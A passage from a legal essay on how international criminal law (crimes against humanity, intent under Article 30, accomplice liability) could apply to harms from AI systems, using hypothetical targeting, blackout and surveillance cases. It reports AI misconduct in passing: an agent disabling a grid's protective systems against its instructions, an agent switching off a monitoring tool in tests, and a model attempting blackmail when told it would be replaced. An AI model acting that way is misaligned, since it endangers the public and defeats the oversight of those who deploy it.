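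The footnote does not cover a company that ignores warnings merely to save money, because the company is not trying to encourage the damage. Suppose a developer receives reports that its agents keep disabling hospital equipment, and does nothing because a recall would be expensive. That is disgraceful and may well be a crime under national law, but it falls outside the footnote. So does the conduct of the chief executive in Case 3, who read the safety team's memo and rejected the delay.

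The policy requirement may apply only at the ICC. The Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges abandoned it in 2002, and Wilmshurst and colleagues think it is less clear that customary law requires it. A national court applying customary law might therefore convict without proof of a policy, but it would still have to find an attack directed against a civilian population, which is the more serious obstacle in Case 3.

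### What counts as an organisation

If no state is behind an attack, the law requires an organisation behind it. The ICC (2010) had to decide what counts as an organisation when its prosecutor asked for permission to investigate the violence after Kenya's December 2007 election. Groups associated with one political party had attacked people they took to be supporters of another, members of the victims' groups had retaliated, and police had killed many people. Some of the attackers belonged to loose local networks that looked nothing like a government or an army.

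The majority authorised the investigation. They reasoned that a group's formal nature and level of organisation should not be decisive, and that judges should consider whether the group can "perform acts which infringe on basic human values". They listed several relevant considerations but said these were not a rigid definition.

Judge Hans-Peter Kaul dissented. The French and Spanish versions of the treaty refer to the policy "of a State or of an organisation", so he thought an entity had to be behind the attack. Because "organisation" appears next to "State", he inferred that the entity should share some of a state's characteristics. He would generally have excluded mobs, criminal gangs and organised crime, even if they committed numerous serious crimes. He feared that the majority's test could turn any infringement of human rights into a crime against humanity. Crimes against humanity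 became a matter for the whole world because states had used their machinery to carry out atrocities as a policy, and in his view "cruelty or mass victimization" alone did not make a crime international. In another dissent the next year (ICC, 2011), he wrote that the crimes alleged against Francis Muthaura, Uhuru Kenyatta and Mohammed Ali belonged before Kenya's own courts.

Hansen (2011) warned that a high threshold could exclude highly organised mass violence in other countries from the ICC's jurisdiction. This objection is strong if the crime is meant to protect civilians from anyone able to attack them on a large scale, but less persuasive if, as Kaul thought, the crime exists because of what states and state-like bodies can do.

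The Kenya case did not involve companies, but the majority's test and Judge Kaul's can both be applied to them. Kaul quoted a legal dictionary that gives a corporation as an example of an organisation. The main features the judges named compare as follows with those of a typical frontier developer.

| Feature | ICC majority | Judge Kaul | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible command or hierarchy | Named | Named | Yes |
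| Means to attack civilians on a large scale | Named | Named | Depends on its systems and its control over them |
| Control of territory | Named | Helpful but unnecessary | No |
| Crimes against civilians as a primary purpose | Named | Not named | No |
| Intention to attack civilians, stated or implied | Named | Not named | Normally no |
| Common purpose over a prolonged period | Not named | Named | Yes |
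| Power to impose its policy on members and punish them | Not named | Named | Yes, over employees |

A large company fits Kaul's stricter list better than many of the Kenyan groups would have, because it has managers, rules and a disciplinary system. But Kaul added in a footnote that an organisation should have a structure and capacity similar to those of an organised armed group, which most companies lack. A developer whose agents run inside thousands of electricity firms and hospitals might have the capacity, if it can direct those agents. In 2021 the ICC's trial judges used a test closer to the majority's when they convicted Dominic Ongwen, a commander in the Lord's Resistance Army. They asked whether the group had enough resources, means and capacity to carry out the attack. The Office of the Prosecutor relied on that test in its draft when it said that corporations could qualify in appropriate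 cases.

A company can probably be an organisation under Article 7. If a mining firm used autonomous drones to drive villagers off its land and kill those who returned, it could have an organisational policy without any government's involvement. The ICC could then charge the managers who carried out that policy.

### Why the blackout may fit none of the four crimes

The deaths in Case 3 are probably numerous enough for the attack to count as "widespread". The Kenya judges accepted that a single inhumane act of extraordinary magnitude can meet that requirement, and 6,000 deaths in three countries are a good candidate. A defence lawyer would argue that one change to the grid settings is not a "course of conduct" involving multiple acts. A prosecutor would answer that the change killed 6,000 people, and a court could accept either argument.

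The prosecution would then fail on the other requirements. Nobody directed anything at the civilian population, whose members were incidental victims of a software migration. The developer and the electricity company both had policies on releasing and using the agent, but neither had a policy of attacking civilians. If the blackout had killed 60,000 people, or six million, the case for calling it widespread would be overwhelming, but the other elements would still be missing. The majority and Kaul disagreed about organisations, but not about this. One earlier decision the majority relied on required an attack to be thoroughly organised even if it had many victims.

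The same technical failure could be a crime against humanity in other circumstances. The Office of the Prosecutor's draft lists hacking a power grid as a way to commit murder, if the hacker intends to kill or knows that people will die in the ordinary course of events. If a government had used the agent to cut off heating to a rebellious region as part of a campaign against its people, a prosecutor would have an attack, a policy and a civilian target.

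The agent's own conduct is hard to treat as the missing attack. It broke its instructions and disabled the grid's protective systems, but it did so to get past an obstacle to its task, and the people who depended on the grid were not its target. A group of AI agents could not readily count as the organisation either. Kaul's definition begins with "a collectivity of persons", and the majority's considerations, such as responsible command, also assume human members. Applying them to software would come close to the extension by analogy that the principle of legality forbids.

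### Whether releasing a dangerous system is itself an attack

A prosecutor could instead build the case around the decision to release the agent. The developer is an organisation, and its chief executive adopted a plan to release the agent after reading that a serious accident at a customer was a real possibility. An attack need not be military, and the victims were civilians who died in large numbers. On this argument, the crime against humanity is the policy of knowingly deploying a dangerous AI system, which exposes a population to mass death.

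Article 7 requires a policy "to commit such attack", which is different from a policy of taking risks with people's lives. If taking such risks were enough, a great deal of ordinary business would qualify. Cigarette companies know that their products will kill many of their customers. Researchers can estimate how many people the smoke from a coal-fired power station will kill each year, and those people, unlike smokers, did not choose the exposure. Even a judge willing to apply Article 7 to coal companies would have little room to do so, because the ICC's *Elements of Crimes* requires the article to be "strictly construed". According to Opinio Juris' *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025), many proposals for controlling the most capable AI would create a new global body. Others would have states define a new crime.

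The argument is much stronger if the company has chosen the people who will bear the risk. Suppose a developer tests an unsafe medical agent in refugee camps because the residents cannot sue. It learns that the agent is sending treatable patients away to die, and it extends the trial to more camps because the deaths provide useful data. The patients are then the object of the operation, and the company is promoting the conduct that kills them. A court could plausibly find an organisational policy in this conduct, though the prosecutor would still have to prove the state of mind for murder. By contrast, the chief executive in Case 3 released the agent with an extra monitor, which is evidence that the executive wanted it to do less harm.

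## Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the ICC may convict a person only if they committed the "material elements" of a crime with intent and knowledge, unless the treaty provides otherwise. This rule is much easier to apply to a militia leader who orders a massacre than to a commander or executive who did not want anyone to die but had some warning that things might go wrong. Most of the people in Cases 1 and 3 are in the latter position.

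### Conduct, consequence and circumstance

Article 30 divides a crime into conduct, consequences and circumstances, with a test for each. Conduct is what the accused did, such as firing a missile, and the accused must have meant to do it. A consequence is a result, such as a death, and the accused must have meant to cause it or been aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A circumstance is a fact that already holds, such as a building being a school, and the accused must have been aware of it.

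Suppose an officer burns down a barn to deprive the enemy of grain, knowing that prisoners are locked inside and can't get out. Under Article 30, that knowledge means the officer intends to kill them, even though the officer would be pleased if they all got out.

Someone who wants a result can have intent with far less confidence that it will happen. Greipl (2023) explains in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes* that most scholars think Article 30 follows national law on this point, so a person who sets out to kill has intent even if success looks very unlikely. A minority think the words "intent and knowledge" require a high degree of certainty in this situation too. On the majority's reading, a sniper who tries to kill a civilian from an extreme distance has intent even if the chance of success is one in a hundred, but someone who doesn't care whether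 the civilian dies can think the death as likely as not and still lack intent. This difference matters for AI because hardly anyone who builds or uses these systems wants the accidents.

A weapon that learns can complicate a case even when the killing is deliberate. Greipl imagines a soldier who sends such a weapon to kill a wounded enemy, but it kills a different wounded enemy nearby. When a gunman misses his target and kills someone else, national courts often transfer his intent to the actual victim. Greipl is cautious about the comparison because the weapon's own behaviour came between the soldier's act and the death, which may make it harder to show that the act caused the death.

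Article 30 applies unless the treaty provides otherwise, and the exceptions can favour either the prosecution or the defence. Recruiting children under 15 is a war crime if the recruiter "knew or should have known" their age, and military commanders can be held responsible for their troops' crimes on a similar standard. Genocide, torture and pillage instead require a special purpose in addition to intent and knowledge. No exception explicitly mentions recklessness.

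### How the judges arrived at virtual certainty

The ICC first read Article 30 more loosely. In January 2007 its judges sent Thomas Lubanga, the leader of a Congolese militia, to trial for recruiting child soldiers. They held that Article 30 also covers dolus eventualis, the civil-law relative of recklessness, in which a person foresees a harm and accepts it. The trial judges later summarised this view in the International Criminal Court's *Judgment pursuant to Article 74 of the Statute* (2012). If the accused knew of a substantial risk and went ahead, a court could infer acceptance from that alone. If the risk was low, the accused must have "clearly or expressly accepted" the result. Badar (2009), in *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute*, notes that the panel that sent Lubanga to trial avoided relying on dolus eventualis in September 2008, in the case of Germain Katanga and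 Mathieu Ngudjolo Chui.

Another panel rejected it outright in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose fighters had gone into the Central African Republic in 2002. In the International Criminal Court's *Decision Pursuant to Article 61(7)(a) and (b) of the Rome Statute* (2009), the panel reasoned that Article 30 refers to a consequence that "will occur", and that the drafters could have written "may occur" if they had wanted to include mere possibilities. The panel defined the standard as "virtual certainty", meaning that the result will follow unless something unforeseen prevents it.

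The judges also relied on the drafting record. A 1996 compilation of proposals contained a paragraph defining recklessness, with a note that recklessness and dolus eventualis needed further thought. Later drafts omitted dolus eventualis, and a working group deleted the recklessness paragraph at the Rome conference in 1998. The deletion is weaker evidence than the judges suggested. The paragraph would have applied only where the Statute expressly allowed a conviction for recklessness, so the drafters may have dropped it because no crime used it. The judges' conclusion has better support in the rest of the same proposal, which already had intent and knowledge as the general rule and whose wording on consequences passed into Article 30 without the square brackets that mark disputed text.

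Prosecutors had charged Bemba as a joint perpetrator, relying partly on how the same troops had behaved in earlier campaigns. Under this reading, the panel found that he lacked the necessary state of mind for that charge and sent him to trial as a commander instead. The troops' past crimes were evidence of what they might do next, much as a targeting system's past errors would be, but they were not enough to support the original charge.

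The judges who convicted Lubanga in 2012 adopted virtual certainty, but a majority of them reasoned that because nobody can know the future, the accused can only know of a risk that the consequence will occur. They added that "a low risk will not be sufficient", but did not say clearly how high the risk had to be. The judges who convicted Katanga in March 2014 were clearer. They required certainty that is "near but not absolute", meaning that the accused must find it "nigh on impossible" to imagine the result not happening, according to an extract published by the Case Matrix Network, an online collection of rulings. In December 2014 the International Criminal Court's appeal judges confirmed virtual certainty in Lubanga's case, and it remains the Court's position.

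Most scholars agree that Article 30 excludes conscious risk-taking. Greipl lists several who disagree, including Antonio Cassese, the Yugoslavia tribunal's first president, who thought the article could include some of it. Kai Ambos, whom Badar quotes in a second article, pointed out that some versions of dolus eventualis depend on how much the accused knew, and that Article 30 might include those. The wording gives the dissenters some support, since in everyday English "in the ordinary course of events" describes what normally happens, which is a lower bar than near-inevitability. But Article 22 tells the ICC to interpret ambiguous definitions in favour of the accused, which makes the looser reading difficult to adopt.

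### The Yugoslavia tribunal's lower standard

The statute of the Yugoslavia tribunal had no equivalent of Article 30, so its judges worked from treaties and custom. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, lists "wilfully" making civilians the object of attack as a grave breach. Coco quotes the Red Cross commentary on the protocol, under which "wilfully" covers a person who accepts that a result may happen without being certain of it, but not a person who doesn't think about it.

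The tribunal followed that commentary in 2003, holding that an attacker could direct violence at civilians deliberately or through recklessness, but not through mere negligence. It made that ruling when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo while they sniped at and shelled its residents. Its appeal judges agreed in 2006 and confirmed the rule in 2008 in the case of Pavle Strugar, a general whose troops had shelled the old town of Dubrovnik.

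The tribunal also accepted a lower mental standard for killings than the ICC does. Its judges convicted people who had inflicted serious injury in "reckless disregard of human life", and in one case held that dolus eventualis was enough for murder. They never fully settled how large the risk had to be. The Bemba decision quotes a 1999 appeal judgment that referred to results that were "most likely" to follow. It also quotes a 2001 decision in which the judges remarked that equating this with dolus eventualis seemed to lower the standard back to a possibility.

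The two courts applied different law, so both can be right. Under Article 22(3), the Rome Statute does not affect whether conduct is criminal under international law independently of it. A national court that applies customary law might therefore convict a reckless commander whom the ICC would have to acquit. But Galić's troops attacked a city's residents for almost two years, and no tribunal has used this recklessness standard to convict an officer who trusted a faulty machine.

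Coco thinks the recklessness standard would cover the general who ignores an autonomous weapon's past errors. It is less clear whether it covers the commander in Case 1, because the liaison engineer had said that such errors were now rare.

### Reading risk into the crime of attacking civilians

Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, has proposed that the ICC interpret the war crime of attacking civilians to cover a person who knowingly accepts the risk of killing civilians in an AI-powered attack. Her article *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021) deals with semi-autonomous weapons and AI support for targeting.

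A judge who wanted to accept recklessness for the war crime of attacking civilians could start from the exception in Article 30 of the Rome Statute for crimes that provide otherwise, and from the crime's origin in Protocol I, where "wilfully" includes recklessness. But the Court's *Elements of Crimes* requires that the perpetrator "intended" civilians to be the object of the attack, and judges would have to give that word a broader meaning than it has in Article 30.

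Bo also expects the change to achieve less than hoped. According to the Asser Institute's *New publication autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* (2021), Bo thinks that when people and machines choose targets together, the people would usually not meet even the lower standard. Automation changes what they notice and understand, and people cannot consciously accept a risk they have not noticed. The operator in Case 1 had thirty seconds and eleven launches to watch, and never opened the school's entry. The operator would very likely be acquitted under a recklessness rule, and probably should be.

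Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) describes a weapon that is instructed to attack tanks but goes after a bus full of civilians, while its operator fails to suspend the attack. The operator's liability may depend on whether they missed the danger or saw it and carried on. Coco suggests that a user who has a duty to stop a system, realises what it is doing and deliberately lets it continue could be guilty by omission. An operator who can see the passengers and leaves the missile on course is close to certain that they will die. Convicting that operator would not require lowering the mental standard in Article 30, but a prosecutor would still have to show that the Statute punishes the failure to act.

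The trial judges in Katanga's case offered another route to intent. They accepted that an indiscriminate attack can amount to an intentional attack on civilians, especially if the harm to civilians is so great that the attacker appears to have meant it, or if a weapon with inherently indiscriminate effects lands where civilians are present. They added that an indiscriminate attack does not automatically qualify, because the attacker's state of mind is decisive. An attack using a drone that cannot tell a tractor from a tank, sent over farmland at harvest time, might well qualify. This reasoning fits the system in Case 1 poorly, because that system usually identifies its targets correctly.

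The Katanga reasoning is also of little help when a weapon works as intended and then suddenly changes its behaviour. Massingham and McKenzie give the example of a machine that rewrites its own code and overrides a prohibition on targeting civilians. Its operator "might not be 'virtually certain'" of the relevant facts, and the Rome Statute does not offer liability for recklessness as an alternative.

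### Honest mistakes

Under Article 32 of the Statute, a mistake of fact does not have to be reasonable to be a defence. If the commander in Case 1 honestly believed that the school was a barracks, the commander was not aware of the fact that makes the strike a crime, however careless the belief. A prosecutor would have to argue that the belief was not honest, which is easier the more far-fetched the belief is. Carelessness does matter when a crime requires only that the accused "should have known" a fact, such as the age of a child soldier.

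Mistakes about the law are usually no excuse. Suppose an officer sees children in the playground but lets the launch go ahead because the screen still shows "barracks" and the officer thinks that label makes the strike legal. The officer knows the facts but is wrong about the law.

The liaison engineer's assurance supports the commander's defence by giving a reason for the commander's belief. It also does the engineer little harm at the ICC, because telling a customer that a fault is rare without having seen a relevant test is reckless at worst, unless the engineer knew that the update had not worked.

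### Two hundred strikes at a 3% error rate

A small risk can become a near certainty when it is repeated many times. A hypothetical targeting system that misidentifies 3% of its targets is probably correct on any one strike. But if its errors are independent, the chance of at least one misidentification in 200 strikes is 1 − 0.97^200, or about 99.8%.

| Strikes | Expected errors | Chance of at least one error |
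|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 50 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 100 | 3 | 95% |
| 200 | 6 | 99.8% |

A commander who knows the error rate and launches all 200 strikes is virtually certain that some will hit the wrong target, but does not know which ones. Does the commander know that a crime will occur?

There is a respectable case for saying yes. Article 30 doesn't require the accused to know who the victim will be, and a terrorist who leaves a bomb in a railway station usually doesn't. The ICC's judges have also looked at plans as a whole, asking whether Lubanga was aware that carrying out his group's common plan would lead to the recruitment of children under 15, without asking what he knew about each child. The decision to run a long campaign with no human approval is also a kind of plan, and if that decision is the relevant conduct, the 99.8% is the relevant number.

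But the station bomber knows that the people on the platform are civilians, whoever they turn out to be, whereas the commander reasonably believes that each target is military. The war crime of attacking civilians consists of directing an attack at them, which is different from being sure that at least one target has been misidentified.

The argument would also apply to mistakes by human pilots and analysts. If they misidentified 5% of targets, a commander who relied on them could expect ten errors in 200 strikes and would be even more certain of at least one. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* reports Heller's view that autonomous weapons would be more accurate than people. If Heller is right, courts applying a rule based on the total number of expected errors could convict a commander who had reduced civilian deaths. They could also convict nearly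 anyone who has directed a long air campaign, including careful commanders. The laws of war require feasible precautions and do not treat every honest error that remains as a crime.

So knowing the total is probably not enough, at least for the crime of attacking civilians. For murder, the question is whether the accused knew that deaths would follow, so the argument from the total is somewhat stronger. But a court would still have to separate the unlawful deaths from those allowed under the laws of war.

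In Case 1, the 3% is a share of the civilian buildings that once had a military use, not of strikes, so the share of strikes that are wrong can be much higher. Suppose the area contains 1,000 such buildings and only 20 real barracks. The system would mark about 30 of the civilian buildings and, if it found them all, the 20 barracks. Of the 50 strikes, 60% would then be wrong. A commander who knew these numbers would know that each launch was more likely than not to hit civilians. That is not virtual certainty for any one building, but the campaign as a whole would look much like the indiscriminate attacks the Katanga judges had in mind.

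The errors may not be independent either, since errors that come from one out-of-date database will tend to occur together. In an extreme case, there might be a 3% chance that the database is corrupt and every strike is wrong, and a 97% chance that every strike is right. The average error rate is still 3%, but the chance of at least one error in 200 strikes falls to 3%. Prosecutors would need expert evidence about how the errors arise and evidence that the accused understood this.

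Greipl distinguishes between reliability and predictability. A system is reliable if it usually does its task without failing, and predictable if people can anticipate what it will do next. Users rely on a mental model of the system, built from its past performance and their own training, and that model is least trustworthy when battlefield conditions differ from test conditions. A commander can therefore know a system's exact error rate without being able to foresee the particular error that causes harm.

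### A 10% chance of catastrophe

A developer who believes that a model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe is in a very different position from the commander, because there is only one release and it will probably cause no catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill 6,000 people, as in Case 3, the expected toll is 600 deaths, which is more than the commander's six mistaken strikes would kill unless each killed at least 100 people. But the commander is close to certain that some civilians will be hit, while the developer is far from certain that anyone will be harmed. Article 30 depends on how sure the accused was, regardless of the size of the harm.

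Repetition helps a prosecutor less here. Ten releases, each with an independent 10% risk of catastrophe, would give a 65% chance of at least one. Reaching 99% would take 44 releases, and a catastrophe would probably have happened well before the last of them.

Dolus eventualis, as the ICC's judges described it in 2007, would cover some of these developers but not others. If a 10% risk is substantial, a court can infer that a developer accepted the result from its decision to go ahead. If the risk is low, a prosecutor needs evidence such as an email saying that the deaths would be acceptable. A developer that spends heavily on safeguards can say that it never accepted the result. Whether 10% is low surely should depend on what the harm would be, but the 2007 test doesn't include that factor.

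The chief executive in Case 3 had figures from the safety team showing that the agent switched off a monitoring tool in two of 1,000 simulated tasks. If that rate held among customers, there would be about a 99.8% chance of at least one repeat in 3,000 similar tasks. So the chief executive could be virtually certain that the agent would disable a safety tool somewhere, but in most workplaces nobody would die as a result. For murder, the chief executive must have been virtually certain of deaths. The safety team's memo, which called a serious accident a real possibility, is far from enough to prove that.

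### Commanders who avoid finding out

A rule that depends on what people actually knew gives them a reason not to find out. Jonathan Kwik studies this problem in *I Plead Ignorance* (2026), arguing that modern AI is so unpredictable and unintuitive that users of autonomous weapons can remain ignorant of the danger even after an earlier incident has killed or injured civilians.

Kwik shows this through targeting scenarios and then a formal model, which traces a user's state of mind from the moment the user learns of an incident and either orders an inquiry or does not. Armies have a duty to monitor their weapons and study the results of their strikes. But a user who does so properly may gain the knowledge that makes a later strike a crime, so a user who neglects the duty is safer from criminal liability.

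In Case 1 the commander faces this choice on day eight, knowing of two errors. A review might turn up the annex, which would make an unsupervised launch at a converted building much harder to defend. Without a review, the commander knows only that two errors occurred. Any commander would recognise the pattern if a soldier had twice fired at ambulances, but two wrong labels from an image classifier may have nothing in common that a person can see.

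*Elements of Crimes* allows judges to infer knowledge from the circumstances, and a commander who refuses to open a report for fear of its contents probably suspects what it says. But judges would have to infer that the commander was virtually certain the system would hit civilians, and suspecting that it has a fault falls short of that.

The incentive may also be weaker at the ICC than Kwik's model implies. Knowing about a 3% error rate probably wouldn't be enough to convict anyone there, so a commander who investigates has little to fear from the Court unless the findings are very bad. The incentive would be stronger before a court that accepts recklessness, because awareness of a moderate risk could be enough for a conviction.

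### What a developer's own safety tests would prove

Frontier developers do investigate, and they publish some of what they find. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a document of test results released with the model in May 2025, describes a fictional office scenario in which the model learned that it would soon be replaced by a newer system. In one version, it tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs. A prosecutor could easily use this to prove that the company knew the model was capable of blackmail. But the testers had deliberately left the model few other options, so the figure doesn't establish how often it would attempt blackmail in ordinary use, let alone that anyone would be hurt.

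Developers also publish overall judgements of risk, and these tend to favour the defence. In October 2025 Anthropic released a pilot report on sabotage by its own models. It judged the risk that they would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe to be very low but not negligible. If the executives honestly held that view, they were far from virtually certain that a catastrophe would follow. Under a recklessness standard, the report would prove that the company had foreseen the danger, but it would also be evidence that the company had a reason to think the risk was acceptable. Private messages in which the same people gave a much higher figure would help a prosecutor more than the published documents.

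OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 shows how strong the evidence of a company's knowledge could be. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had shelved the model's planned October release. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

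Suppose OpenAI had released the model anyway and it had then caused a disaster by straying outside its task, as the agent does in Case 3. Prosecutors could have shown that the model failed a test for the relevant kind of behaviour and that the company overrode its own standard. It would be hard to find better evidence of recklessness, but it would not show that anyone at OpenAI was virtually certain people would die. OpenAI's decision to hold the model back could matter in a case against another developer, who would find it difficult to argue that no responsible company delays a release over such results. But that argument concerns whether a risk was justified, which is not part of the test in Article 30.

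A prosecutor must also show that a particular person had the knowledge. A published report proves that its authors knew what was in it, and perhaps that the executives who approved it did. Everyone else at the company could have read it, but that only supports an argument that they should have known. Internal documents are often better evidence. The memo in Case 3 has a named author, a named reader and a date before the release. A prosecutor would also want to know who chose to tell customers only of "occasional instruction-following errors", and why. If the developer had given customers the safety team's figures, the electricity company would also have known some of what the developer knew.

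All these documents concern what a system might do. In Case 2, however, the chief executive had a report when renewing the contract in July that police were already detaining people on the list, and the head of policy considered it credible. Someone with that information would not need statistics to know that the detentions would continue.

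## Developers as accomplices to the users of their systems

In Case 2, the interior ministry detained people, and the developer sold it a tool that made the work quicker and more thorough. The developer's chief executive detained no one. Someone who helps another person commit a crime is an accomplice, usually charged with aiding and abetting.

A developer can be an accomplice only if someone else commits a crime. Coco points out that if a fully autonomous system does everything itself, nobody has committed the crime that the developer supposedly assisted, because a machine cannot form the mental element. This rules out accomplices in Case 3. Case 1 probably has none at the ICC either, since the commander honestly believed the buildings were barracks, which left no crime for the liaison engineer to abet. In Case 2, the ministry's officials committed crimes, and several people at the developer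 helped them.

### What a helper must do and know

Under the customary law that the Yugoslavia tribunal applied, an accomplice's help must have a substantial effect on the crime. Moral support can be enough. The help may come from far away and long before the crime, and the prosecutor does not have to show that the crime would have failed without it. The accomplice and the perpetrator need not have agreed on anything.

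The helper must also know that the act assists the crime, but need not want the crime to happen. Even for genocide, a helper who knows that the killers intend to destroy a group does not have to share that intent. The tribunal's judges required only that the helper be aware that the perpetrators would probably commit one of several crimes, as long as they went on to commit one of them. Someone who lends trucks to a militia that is plainly about to expel or kill the people of a village can't escape liability by saying they didn't know which it would do.

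Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute adds that the helper must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. If a man buying petrol tells the shopkeeper that he is going to burn down his neighbour's house, and the shopkeeper sells it to him because the shop sells to everyone, the shopkeeper knows that the petrol will help the arsonist, but helping him is not the shopkeeper's purpose. In 2016, in a case about witnesses whom Bemba's defence team had corrupted, ICC trial judges held that a helper must aim to facilitate the offence and that knowing the effect of the help is not enough. They did not, however, require the help to be substantial.

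Purpose is hard to prove, but a court may infer it from how the helper did business. In *People v. Lauria* (1967), a conspiracy case about a telephone answering service that knew some of its customers were prostitutes, a California appeal court said that intent could be inferred from inflated prices, a product with no legitimate use, or sales far larger than any lawful demand. It upheld the dismissal of the charges because the service had none of these features. The ICC is not bound by that ruling, but the reasoning is sensible, and under it, supplying a system adapted to find believers would be much stronger evidence of purpose than supplying a general-purpose chatbot.

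Article 25(3)(d) gives prosecutors a way around the purpose requirement. It covers a person who contributes "in any other way" to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose. The contribution must be intentional, but the person need only know that the group intends to commit the crime. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor wrote in its March 2025 draft policy that this provision "might be especially effective" against people who facilitate cyber-enabled crimes. Coco gives the example of a technology supplier that provides or maintains an AI system for a client it knows has criminal plans.

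In 2014 the ICC convicted Katanga under Article 25(3)(d) for conduct close to supply. He had helped to get weapons and ammunition to the militia that attacked the village of Bogoro in 2003, and the court sentenced him to 12 years in prison. But the judges tied his knowledge to particular crimes. They acquitted him of the rapes and sexual slavery that followed the attack because those crimes were not part of the militia's common purpose. On that approach, an engineer who knows that a ministry plans mass detentions would not automatically be liable for torture in the camps.

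Courts also have to decide how small a contribution can be and still make someone liable. In 2011 another ICC panel declined to send Callixte Mbarushimana to trial. He was the Paris-based secretary of a Rwandan rebel group and had put out its press releases. The panel reasoned that unless a contribution had to be significant, a criminal group's landlord, its grocer and even people who paid taxes to it could all be guilty. A company that hosts a ministry's email is in roughly the grocer's position, unlike one that builds the ministry's detention list. Wilmshurst and colleagues nevertheless advise providers of cloud storage and AI tools to include complicity in international crimes in their due diligence, especially as armed forces come to depend on these services.

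### Help that was not aimed at the crime

For about a year, an additional requirement that help be "specifically directed" at the crimes looked as if it might protect most suppliers. Momčilo Perišić had been chief of the Yugoslav army's general staff while it sent ammunition, fuel and officers to the Bosnian Serb army. In 2011 the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted him of aiding and abetting that army's crimes in Sarajevo and Srebrenica and sentenced him to 27 years. Its appeal judges acquitted him in February 2013, holding that the requirement applied and that judges must examine it explicitly when the helper was far from the scene. The Bosnian Serb army was fighting a war as well as murdering civilians, and Perišić had supported the war.

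That September, the appeal judges of the Special Court for Sierra Leone refused to follow this ruling and upheld the 50-year sentence of Charles Taylor, a former president of Liberia who had supplied arms and ammunition to rebels in Sierra Leone. They held that under customary law the help must have a substantial effect on the crime and be given knowingly, but need not be specifically directed at the crime. In January 2014 the Yugoslavia tribunal's own appeal judges agreed, expressly rejecting the Perišić approach in the case of Nikola Šainović and other Serbian officials. In 2015 they ordered the retrial of two Serbian security officials, partly because the trial judges had required specific direction.

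So the weight of authority is now against the requirement, and I think rightly. The rule let a man who knew about massacres keep supplying those responsible because they also had lawful work to do.

The rule had a serious purpose, though. A government that arms an ally in a long war nearly always knows that some of the ally's soldiers will commit crimes, and few people would imprison every official who approved such a shipment. AI companies are in a similar position when they sell the same product to many parts of a government. Under the Perišić ruling, a developer whose general-purpose model serves both a secret police force and the tax office would be fairly safe from criminal liability, even if it knew what the police were doing. Under the Taylor ruling, its staff risk liability once they know of the crimes and the model makes a real difference to those crimes.

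### Suppliers of gas and chemicals

The best-known supplier case concerned Zyklon B, a pesticide that the Hamburg firm Tesch & Stabenow sold for fumigating buildings and clothing. The firm also supplied it to Auschwitz, where the SS used it to murder people. In March 1946 a British military court tried the firm's owner, Bruno Tesch, its deputy manager, Karl Weinbacher, and a technician, Joachim Drosihn. They were charged with supplying the gas knowing that the SS would use it to kill Allied nationals.

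The central issue at trial was what the defendants knew. Former employees testified that they had seen a travel report in which Tesch described advising the German military on killing Jews with the gas in closed rooms. Tesch denied it, and nobody produced the report. The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher, who ran the firm during Tesch's frequent absences, and both were hanged. It acquitted Drosihn. The judge advocate had advised the court that Drosihn's knowledge would not matter unless he could influence or prevent the supply.

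An American tribunal at Nuremberg reached a different result in 1948 when it tried directors of the chemical company IG Farben. Some of them sat on a supervisory body of Degesch, a firm that also supplied Zyklon B. The judges accepted that the SS had used it for mass murder, but acquitted the directors on this count. They reasoned that large orders from the camps did not prove the directors knew of the killings, because crowded camps also needed large amounts of pesticide. High usage figures from a ministry would similarly be weak evidence that an AI developer knew of crimes, since lawful use could also explain them.

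Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. The chemical has industrial uses but is also used to make mustard gas, which Saddam Hussein's forces dropped on Iranians and Iraqi Kurds. In 2005 a court in The Hague convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the evidence did not show that he had known of an intent to destroy the Kurds. In 2007 an appeal court found that he knew Iraq would use the gas in the ordinary course of events, and it raised the sentence to 17 years. The Dutch Supreme Court cut the sentence by six months in 2009 because the case had taken too long.

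Van Anraat and Tesch both sold chemicals for profit. Neither court treated this motive as a defence, because neither had to find that the supplier wanted the victims to die. Both men would have been harder to convict at the ICC under Article 25(3)(c), which requires an accomplice to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime.

### Suppliers of surveillance software

The real cases closest to Case 2 are French, and no court has yet ruled on anyone's guilt in them. In 2007 the company Amesys signed a contract to sell Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya technology to intercept and analyse communications. The International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH) and a French partner organisation filed a criminal complaint in 2011. According to FIDH's *Surveillance and torture in Egypt and Libya*, Libyan victims told judges how the security services had identified them through surveillance, then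 arrested and tortured them.

Paris prosecutors saw too little evidence to investigate Amesys, but an investigating judge went ahead with an investigation in 2012. TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives* reports that dozens of documents from Gaddafi's security services emerged in 2016, reportedly showing that the regime had used the technology extensively to track opponents. In 2021 judges charged Amesys, two executives and two employees with complicity in torture. In November 2022 the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the charges against Amesys and the executives but cancelled those against the employees.

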